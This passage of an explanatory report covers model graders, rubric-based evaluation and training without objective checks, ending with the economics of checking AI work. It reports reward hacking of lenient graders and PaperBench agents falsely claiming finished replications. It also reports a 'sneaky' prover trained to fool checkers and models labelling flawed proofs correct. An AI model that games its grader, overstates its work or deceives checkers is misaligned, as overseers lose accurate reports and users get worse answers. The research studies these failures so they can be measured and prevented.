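Subtracting is probably better here, since a blank page shouldn't earn points. But under both methods, good features can make up for the fault. A plan that meets all three criteria but shares medical records scores higher than a harmless plan that meets only the local data criterion. If the fault is unacceptable, the town should reject any plan that has it, whatever its score.

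Narrow criteria can catch mistakes that a broad one misses. In the study of Google's health summaries, 93.4% met a general criterion of having no factual errors. But for some questions, physicians had also named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, and 28% of the summaries that had met the general criterion made such a claim. Narrow criteria like these only catch mistakes that the physicians thought of in advance.

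*RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health assistants, found that yes-or-no criteria also made a grader agree more closely with human experts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.43 with broad principles to 0.79 with a tree of narrow questions. The experts who tested the grader hadn't helped write the criteria, which makes the result more convincing. But kappa was a perfect 1.00 in one of the four categories, so some of the items may have been very easy to judge.

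### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and more than 48,000 distinct criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A model grader, GPT-4.1, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points divided by the highest possible total.

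OpenAI compared the model grader's verdicts with those of physicians, and Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on met and unmet criteria and is about 0.5 for random guesses. Agreement between the grader and physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 among the physicians themselves.

*JHealthBench-L* found a less favorable result on 52 other HealthBench cases. Its English-language graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. The two results are compatible because the graders and cases differed, but whether model graders match physicians depends on which graders and cases the evaluators choose.

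A grader that agrees with physicians more than they agree with each other may still be far from perfect. In the Japanese benchmark, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of criteria. If their mistakes are independent, each is right about 86% of the time. A perfect grader would therefore agree with each physician on about 86% of criteria. A grader that agreed on only 77% would still agree with them more than they agree with each other, but it would make many mistakes.

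The two physicians' total scores for the same answer also differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. A rubric score for a single answer is therefore quite imprecise, even when physicians assign it. Averages over thousands of answers are more reliable, as long as the graders aren't all too strict or all too lenient.

Model graders have more trouble with qualities that are harder to define. *DischargeBench* (2026) tested AI systems that explain care at home to simulated patients leaving the hospital. Three model graders rated the quality of the conversations, and their ratings had rank correlations of only 0.28 to 0.29 with physicians' ratings. Two leading models did hardly better than a smaller one. The physicians' ratings didn't separate the conversations well either, because most were 4s or 5s. A grader may therefore be able to confirm that the conversations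 are good but not identify the best ones.

### PaperBench

PaperBench asks AI agents to replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, writing all the code from scratch. Each paper's rubric took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the paper. The rubric is a tree that starts with the replication as a whole, splits it into the paper's main contributions, and keeps dividing until an expert could check each item in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 such items. Each item gets a 1 or a 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the items below it.

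The items cover whether the code looks correct, whether it ran and whether its results match the paper's. Before grading, Starace and colleagues run the agent's code on a fresh machine, so the grader can look at what the code did instead of relying on the agent's description. They also offer a version that examines only the code, which cuts grading costs by about 85%. But for OpenAI's o1 model, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

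To test graders, they had people grade attempts at five papers by hand:

| Grader | F1 score against human grades | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the grader because o1 cost more than twelve times as much for almost the same accuracy. They consider o3-mini a reasonable substitute for a human grader but less accurate than an expert. Their tests didn't include attempts to fool the grader, so its score of 0.83 may overstate how well it would grade an agent that has learned to fool it.

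### What Autorubric standardizes

Evaluators have to make many choices when they use a rubric, and they often make them differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, offer open-source software that makes these choices explicit. By default, it:

- judges each criterion in a separate request, so that an impression of one doesn't affect another;
- shuffles the possible ratings, in case the grader favors the first option;
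- lets the grader answer that it can't assess a criterion;
- requires a short explanation for every verdict.

It can also show the grader examples with correct verdicts, combine votes from several graders and calculate kappa for each criterion. A developer can then see which criteria are unreliable, not just whether the total score looks plausible.

Tests of the software suggest that some criteria suit model graders much better than others. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations, a Gemini grader matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On rating scales for qualities such as helpfulness, it matched the label exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one step 85–93% of the time. A language model also generated the reference labels, so these results are weak evidence of how well the grader would agree with people.

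The choice of grader mattered more than the other settings. With the default settings, Gemini-3-Flash matched 60.4% of the labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0%, and the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B 19.4%. Turning off the shuffling lowered GPT's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points but raised LLaMA's by 4.6. Each setup ran only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a developer should probably test whether a safeguard such as shuffling helps the grader they plan to use. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that consistent verdicts don't show that a rubric measures the right thing.

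### Four known errors

Evaluators can test a grader for particular errors by changing something that shouldn't affect its verdict:

| Error | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Favoring an answer because of its position | Swap the two answers and see whether the grader still picks the same one | Grade both orders and count a split verdict as a tie |
| Rewarding length | Add padding with no new information and see whether the score rises | Correct for length, or give points only for specific content |
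| Favoring its own style | Compare its mistakes on its own bad work with its mistakes on equally bad work by other models | Use several graders from other developers |
| Believing confident claims | Make the same answer sound more certain, or add a false claim that someone has checked it | Give the grader logs and sources, and tell it to ignore unsupported claims |

Estimates of how often the order of two answers changes a grader's verdict vary widely. *LLMAdBench* (2026) swapped the order of paired answers that contained advertising, and eight graders gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older model, chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of the pairs in one set of long texts.

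*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 graders by how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. But a small difference doesn't prove that the order of the answers has no effect. If a grader always picked the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half, the first answer's overall win rate would be exactly 50%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1-mini. Order significantly affected its verdicts on 24 of 29 questions, but it favored the first answer on 17 of the 29, which is not far from half.

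*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that the order in which two answers are shown mostly affects the grader's choice when they are similar in quality. Order is therefore unlikely to make a terrible answer beat an excellent one, but it could easily change the ranking of two leading models. Grading one answer at a time avoids this comparison, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found position bias in rubric grading too, where the order of the possible scores can affect the grade.

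In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and model graders rated how wordy answers were. The model graders' ratings correlated with actual length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's. People presumably considered whether the words were necessary, while the model graders did little more than measure length. The model graders may therefore be bad at telling useful detail from padding, though this doesn't show that they reward long answers.

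Rubrics may reduce the bias toward longer answers, because repeating a point earns nothing extra. Among Google's health summaries, length had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the rubric score. That correlation need not reflect grading errors, since longer answers have room for more of the advice physicians want.

A model can be too lenient when it grades its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned programming tests into rubric criteria, so they knew which criteria each program met. When a program failed a criterion, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as met if GPT-5 had written the program as if an unrelated model had. The ratio is probably so high partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes on other models' programs, as it judged 97% of all criteria correctly.

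HealthBench has no certain answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five graders as the reference. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points too many. Either shift could change the order of leading models. A panel of graders reduced self-preference in their tests but didn't eliminate it.

However, a grader that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated its own work 0.86 points higher than other models' work, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. Controlling for other differences eliminated the apparent self-preference.

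A model grader may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a grader had answered badly and replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model. The grader often chose the substitute too. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

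If uncertainty is the main cause, switching to a grader from another developer won't help much unless the new grader is better at the task. A model that grades physics problems it can't solve is likely to make mistakes no matter who wrote the answers. An answer key or a more capable grader would help more.

In PaperBench, most agents often stopped early, and some claimed to have finished the entire replication when they hadn't. A grader that believed such claims would reward agents for overstating their work. Running the code on a fresh machine helps check claims about its results, but there is no equivalent test for a plan to reduce loneliness. The grader could only check whether the plan's sources support its claims, not whether its confident prediction of success is right.

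### Correcting a score for grader error

Evaluators can often correct an average score even if they can't identify the individual mistakes. Suppose a model grader passes 70% of several thousand AI-written plans. The town asks social workers to grade a small sample of them and finds that the grader passes 90% of the plans they consider good and 40% of those they consider bad. If the true share of good plans is θ, then:

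0.70 = 0.90 × θ + 0.40 × (1 − θ)

This gives θ = 0.60, so only 60% of the plans are good by the social workers' standards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the general formula, which dates from 1978:

θ = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)

Here *p* is the observed pass rate, *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of good work that the grader passes and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of bad work that it rejects. In the example, *q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.90 and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.60.

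Without the correction, this grader makes weak models look better than they are and very strong ones look worse. True rates of 20%, 60% and 100% would appear as 50%, 70% and 90%. The grader also halves the apparent difference between any two models.

Agnoli and colleagues used such a correction when they checked whether the sources cited in Google's health summaries supported the summaries' statements. An automated classifier marked 47.1% of the statements as supported. When people checked 100 statements, they disagreed with the classifier on 19, and in 16 of those cases the classifier had missed real support. The corrected estimate was 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide largely because 100 statements are too few to measure the classifier's error rates precisely.

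A small human sample can give a more accurate estimate without the model grader. If the social workers grade 100 random plans, the share they pass estimates the true rate in the example to within about 10 percentage points. The formula, using the same 100 plans, estimates it to within about 15 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends considering a method called PPI++, which starts from the human pass rate and uses the model grader only to adjust it. Suppose the social workers pass 62% of their sample, and the model grader passes 73% of that sample but 70% of all the plans. The sample was probably slightly better than average, so the method lowers the estimate from 62% to about 60%. In this example, the estimate is accurate to within about 8 points, which would take about 140 human grades without the model. If the grader judged 95% of good plans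 and 95% of bad plans correctly, 100 human grades would give an estimate as accurate as about 500 would alone. A model grader can therefore save a lot of human work only if it is accurate.

Comparing two models is riskier, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. Suppose 60% of model A's plans and 50% of model B's are good. The grader's error rates on A's plans are the same as before, but B writes more smoothly, so the grader passes 60% of B's bad plans instead of 40%. The pass rates are then 70% for A and 75% for B. If the town uses A's error rates to correct both scores, it gets 60% for A and 70% for B. B is 10 points worse than A, but it appears 5 points better in the raw scores and 10 points better after the correction.

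Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with real models on biology questions. He measures a grader's quality by *J* = *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that can't tell good work from bad. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when grading answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when grading answers by Gemma 3. Evaluators should therefore have people grade a sample from each model before trusting a comparison, which reduces the savings from using a model grader.

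### What agreement with experts can't show

The corrected score estimates how often human graders would approve the work, not how often the work would succeed. If social workers overrate plans with many group activities, a model that perfectly reproduces their judgment will overrate those plans too. The correction won't reveal this error because it uses the social workers' verdicts as the ground truth.

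A model grader may also share mistakes with the model it grades. If both learned from similar websites that two medicines are safe to take together when they aren't, the model being graded may recommend the combination and the grader may approve it.

There is some evidence that model graders also share errors with each other. The study that compared ratings of wordiness also found that model graders' ratings of a model's behavior matched the model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behavior did not. Length, formatting and enthusiasm didn't explain this. Using several graders or swapping the order of answers doesn't remove an error that all the graders share. Having people grade a sample can reveal it, but only if they know better than the models. For the two medicines, finding the error would take a pharmacist who knows about the interaction, or records of what happened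 to patients who took both.

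## Can AI be trained on tasks that have no objective check?

Developers have three main ways to train a model on work that no program can score. They can train it on a model grader's scores, change the work so that it is easier to check, or train it on tasks that already have a check and hope the skills carry over. Model graders are riskier in training than in evaluation, because training rewards outputs that the grader mistakenly scores highly.

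### Turning a rubric into a training score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The small model then wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini graded them against the rubric, and training with GRPO made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

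The researchers tried two ways of using the rubric. In one, the grader judged each criterion separately and a program combined the verdicts. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark out of 10. The single mark worked better overall.

The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, than a model trained with the simplest alternative, a mark out of 10 without any rubric. These are relative gains, not percentage points.

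A further experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| A mark out of 10, given with a reference answer at hand | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
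| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a rubric or a reference answer raised the baseline score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Developers may therefore not need experts to write every rubric, but they benefit from good example answers, which may not exist for a new kind of task.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers. If the model had learned to exploit this grader's mistakes during training, the same mistakes would have raised its test score. The GPQA result is more trustworthy because it depends on an answer key, but the gain there was much smaller.

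### When the score rises faster than the quality

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, tested how far a model can exploit its grader. They trained a similar small model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training grader's came from the graders, not the criteria. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

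Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria on which the model had just started to earn credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected. If the model gained credit on 100 equally weighted criteria and all three members rejected the credit for 39 of them, the rate would be 39%.

| Grader used in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
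|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training on medical tasks with the weaker grader, the panel judged about two-thirds of the new credit undeserved. The true share may be higher, because credit counted as deserved if even one panel member approved it. The pattern was the same for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

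The graders made three kinds of mistakes in roughly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, such as one that told a patient to call a doctor when the criterion also required telling her to stop taking a medicine. They also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for discussing the right topic without making the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger grader therefore seems to make fewer mistakes of each kind without eliminating any kind.

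The model trained with the weaker grader still improved for 200 steps on HealthBench, which wasn't used in this training, but it lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the model was still improving at the end. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores wouldn't have known when to stop.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a better grader. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write the same words with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. This narrowing closely followed the panel's scores in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and under the weaker grader it stalled or reversed partway through training.

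### What the rubrics left out

Even a perfect grader rewards only what the rubric mentions. To look for this problem, the researchers asked the panel to compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on a seven-point scale:

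| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

A likely explanation is that the model learned to do what the rubrics rewarded most, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder put effort into what earned a reward. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but it got slightly worse at the second kind. Its answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

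It is hard to balance a rubric between what an answer should and shouldn't say, because a physician can list ten facts that an answer about diabetes should include, but not every misleading thing it might say. HealthBench's physicians gave about 76% of their rubrics' weight to things an answer should contain, so the imbalance isn't limited to rubrics written by models.

The researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would restore quality. The judges that preferred the untrained model were also language models, which may penalize long answers more than patients would. That bias doesn't explain the fall in factual correctness as easily. In medicine, training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader lowered overall quality more than twice as much as training with a better grader.

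### Rubrics that depend on the answers

Criteria can cover more of what matters if the grader writes them after seeing the answers. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that lists how two answers differ and follows a fixed set of general principles to write weighted criteria about those differences. The grader then compares the answers on each criterion, on a scale from −2 to 2.

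Suppose one plan for reducing loneliness offers home visits and another is cheaper. The grader might give the first plan +2 for reaching people who can't go out (weight 5), −1 for cost (weight 3) and 0 for clarity (weight 2). The weighted average is (10 − 3) / 10 = +0.7, so the plan with home visits wins. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 attempts would take 120 comparisons, so during training the system picks one attempt at random and compares the other 15 with it.

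Jia and colleagues trained the same model with different rewards and tested it on five benchmarks. With a conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single number, the average score was 68.4. It was 69.4 when the grader applied the new principles to one answer at a time, and 71.3 when it compared pairs of answers. Most of the improvement came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. That score rose from 43.8 to 54.4, while the score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The training therefore seems to have made the model better at judging creative writing, but there is less evidence that it became a better writer or adviser.

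In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one model to write rubrics and another to grade with them. They use pairs of answers labelled to show which one is preferred. The rubric writer earns a reward when the grader uses its rubric and picks the preferred answer. The two models are trained in turns, so that neither has to adapt to a model that is changing at the same time.

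In one example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. An older grader preferred a detailed answer about armed conflict that never mentioned thumb wars. The new system wrote a rule that the answer must address thumb wars directly, and then chose correctly. But the method can only be as good as the recorded preferences. If those preferences favored flattery, the system would also be rewarded for writing a rubric that favored it.

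On ten measures of how well graders choose between answers, the system averaged 74.8, compared with 70.1 for an earlier one whose writer and grader learned separately. On a benchmark of creative and other writing, it scored only 63.2, where guessing would give about 50. When Xu and colleagues used it to train a small model, results depended on the test:

| Test | Who or what grades it | Before training | After training |
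|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | A program | 77.3 | 80.8 |
| Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval (general requests) | A language model | 41.0 | 53.4 |

The gain was larger where a language model did the grading, although scores on different tests aren't directly comparable. On a creative writing benchmark, the trained model scored 39.3, only half a point higher than a model trained with Gunjal and colleagues' method.

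### Giving credit only for what is there

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make the grader harder to fool by checking as much of each answer as possible with an ordinary program. For a question about a photo of a train timetable, one criterion might be the departure time. A language model copies the time from the answer without seeing the correct time, and a program checks whether they match. Another language model judges criteria that need interpretation, such as whether the explanation makes sense. This second model doesn't see the photo, so it can't fill in facts that the answer left out.

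Their method also gives a score of 0 to any answer that fails an essential criterion, however well it does on the rest.

Across 15 benchmarks of questions about images, the method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. Yu and colleagues picked the best saved version of each model by its average on those same benchmarks, which probably makes both methods look somewhat better than they are. Fixed rules scored many of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored the open-ended ones. The questions have correct final answers, so these results apply only to tasks that are partly checkable.

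*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) reports how often graders give credit for content that a response doesn't contain. In one conversation, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines vary by region, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

To measure how often graders give credit for missing content, researchers had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers trained a model on HealthBench with either grader, the training score rose while the scores from a panel of stronger models fell.

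One undeserved award of points can cause GRPO to make an answer more likely when it should make it less likely. Suppose four answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The third answer is above the mean of 0.55, so training makes it more likely. If 0.2 of its score was undeserved, its correct score is 0.4, which is below the corrected mean of 0.5, so training should have made it less likely.

Fan and Yoon have the grader give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. They also revise the rubric during training to clarify vague wording and give more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing. The timing of these revisions seems to matter, because retraining a model from the start with the final rubric gave only 5% of the full method's gain on one medical benchmark.

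On PubMedQA, whose questions have a known answer of yes, no or maybe, the method scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than standard GRPO with a fixed grader. But it beat the best of the other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### Proofs that can be checked

The second approach is to change the work so that its faults are easier to find. In mathematics, a model can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, but someone still has to state the theorem correctly. Suppose the task is to prove that *x*² − 61*y*² = 1 has a solution in whole numbers where *y* isn't 0. The smallest such solution has a ten-digit *x*. If the formal version leaves out the condition on *y*, Lean will accept a proof that uses *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which doesn't solve the original problem.

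Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Rewarding only the final answer isn't enough either, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and many problems ask for a proof instead of a number. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a model to check written proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The checker then scored the same proofs and earned:

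Reward = 1 − |checker's score − expert's score|

This reward gives a checker full credit for correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if the checker invents the fault it reports. The researchers closed this loophole by training another model to review whether the reported faults were real. The average quality of the checker's reports, as scored by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

They then trained a model to write proofs and review its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the checker's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-review, which had to give the right score and describe real faults. If the description is accurate wherever the model admits a fault, the rewards are:

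| Quality of the proof | What the model claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | It is complete | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | It has minor errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | It is complete | At most 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | It is fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | It is complete | 0 |

The model always receives a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and an even higher one for fixing it. Without this training, the model tended to label its proofs correct even when the checker easily found errors.

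As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find. The researchers had the checker examine each new proof many times and used the reviewer to confirm any errors the checker reported. They used the results to train the checker further, and in the last two rounds this process replaced human scoring entirely. This probably works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one.

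Mathematical experts graded the model's final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results required a large search that started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof, and continued for up to 16 rounds of revision.

This is probably the best evidence that training can work without an answer key or a formal check. But everything that could make a proof wrong is on the page, which isn't true of most work. A plan to reduce loneliness, for example, can have no visible errors and still fail because nobody comes to its lunch club.

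### Training a model to be easy to check

A correct answer can also be hard for people to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems helped it get more answers right, but people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they judged its solutions.

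To prevent this, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model together with a much weaker checker, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In its "helpful" role, the strong model was rewarded for correct solutions that the checker judged correct. In its "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the checker judged correct. The researchers then trained the checker on the sneaky solutions, so each trick stopped working and the strong model had to find another.

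In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The helpful model calculates that Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. A sneaky solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15, and confidently gives her father's age as 75.

As training went on, people judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately, and the model kept about half of the gain in correctness it would have made if trained on correctness alone. But people judged the sneaky solutions less accurately. Convincing a weak checker therefore doesn't prove that a model is honest, and the same method can make a model better at deceiving people.

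The method also needs an answer key to establish which solutions are correct. Shao and colleagues later removed this need by training their checker on experts' scores. Their model reviews its own proofs instead of playing a sneaky role, and their tests measured whether the proofs were correct, not how easily a hurried reader could follow them. Performance and readability may still conflict in newer models such as Astra, whose written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

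### Does practice on mathematics and code carry over?

The third approach is to train on checkable tasks and rely on the skills carrying over to tasks that can't be checked. A model that learns to break a mathematics problem into steps and catch its own mistakes could plausibly also give better advice, but there is little direct evidence for this.

Even among checkable tasks, training on one kind can help or harm performance on another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved performance on puzzles but often reduced it on coding. Training on code improved performance on most other kinds of task for a model that had already been trained to follow instructions. It made a base model worse at most of them, partly because the base model learned the rigid format of the code examples, which made its answers harder to read automatically.

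*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several solutions and found that training on mathematics helped with code, but training on code helped little with mathematics. The paper attributes the weaker gains from code partly to errors in unit tests, so poor verifiers may limit transfer to other tasks as well as progress on the task itself.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) offers a possible reason why some skills carry over and others don't. It labeled the steps in models' reasoning by type and compared how often each type appeared in different fields, using a measure called the Jeffreys divergence:

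*J* = Σ (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *q<sub>i</sub>*) ln(*p<sub>i</sub>* / *q<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* are the shares of step type *i* in the two fields, and *J* is 0 if the shares are identical. *J* was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and tasks that depend on knowledge, and 0.69 between code and those tasks. With only two types of step, a *J* of 0.18 would correspond roughly to the difference between a 50–50 split and a 70–30 split, and 0.69 to the difference between 50–50 and 87–13.

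By this measure, practice on mathematics should help with knowledge-based tasks more than practice on code does. But similar reasoning doesn't guarantee transfer. Mathematics and code were the most similar pair, but training on mathematics often made models worse at coding. *Breaking Barriers* also found that larger models weren't better at transferring skills to new fields.

The best evidence so far on writing and advice comes from DeepSeek-R1. Its scores on open-ended requests were mixed after reasoning practice and rose sharply only once training included judged answers. This suggests that transfer from reasoning practice is a useful addition to judged rewards but a poor substitute for them. Practicing only mathematics might teach a model to think through a patient's question carefully, but it wouldn't reward the model for noticing that the patient is frightened.

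### Who confirmed the gains?

The three approaches suit different tasks, and people have confirmed only some of the gains:

| Approach | Where it is most likely to help | Who or what confirmed the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric rewards | Answers whose good qualities experts can list, such as medical information | Mostly model graders, with smaller gains on tests that have answer keys |
| Trained proof checkers | Arguments whose faults are all on the page | Mathematical experts |
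| Training for legibility | Explanations that a careful reader can check, if answer keys exist for training | People with limited time, on grade-school mathematics |
| Transfer from mathematics and code | Other reasoning tasks | Mostly answer keys and software tests, with model graders for open-ended requests |

Rubric rewards apply to the widest range of tasks, but the evidence that they work is the weakest. The original study used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers in both training and testing, and later studies mostly replaced it with stronger language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human graders on single criteria and found about as much agreement as people have with each other. But agreement on single criteria doesn't show whether people would prefer the trained model's answers as a whole. Physicians could settle this by comparing answers from before and after training,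 without a rubric and without knowing which is which.

None of these methods trains a model on the delayed outcome. If a model writes a plan to reduce loneliness among older residents, a rubric can reward the plan for including home visits, and a checker can confirm that its budget adds up. But the plan's effect on loneliness three years later would influence the training only if someone measured it and used the results to revise the rubric.

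## When does the cost of checking decide whether a task is automated?

An AI system can do a job fairly well and still not be worth using, because somebody has to find its mistakes. Whether a company uses it depends on how often the work is wrong, how much a check costs, and who pays for a mistake nobody catches.

### A worked decision

Suppose an accountant charges $100 to prepare a small company's tax return. An AI system does it for $2 and gets it right 80% of the time. If a check finds a mistake, the accountant redoes the return for $100. When the company's records are digital, a reliable check costs $30, so the average cost per return is:

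2 + 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 52

If the records are a box of paper receipts, the checker has to repeat most of the work and charges $90. The total is then $2 + $90 + $20 = $112, which is more than the accountant charges. The AI system is as cheap and accurate as before, but using it with a check is now the worse choice. With these numbers, it is the better choice only if the check costs less than $78.

The company could also skip the check. If an undetected mistake costs it *L* dollars, an unchecked return costs an average of 2 + 0.2*L* dollars, which is less than $52 whenever *L* is below $250. When the check costs $90, the alternative is the accountant at $100, so skipping the check is cheaper whenever *L* is below $490.

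| Cost of an undetected mistake to the company | Cheapest option if a check costs $30 | Cheapest option if a check costs $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $250 | AI without a check | AI without a check |
| $250 to $490 | AI with a check | AI without a check |
| Above $490 | AI with a check | Accountant |

An expensive check can therefore keep a job with people, but it can also lead a company to use AI without checking.

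The company's choice can be bad for others. Suppose a mistake costs the company $200, and a bank that relied on the return loses $800. The company skips the $30 check because an unchecked return costs it only $42 on average. Once the bank's losses are included, an unchecked return costs $202 on average, almost four times as much as a checked one.

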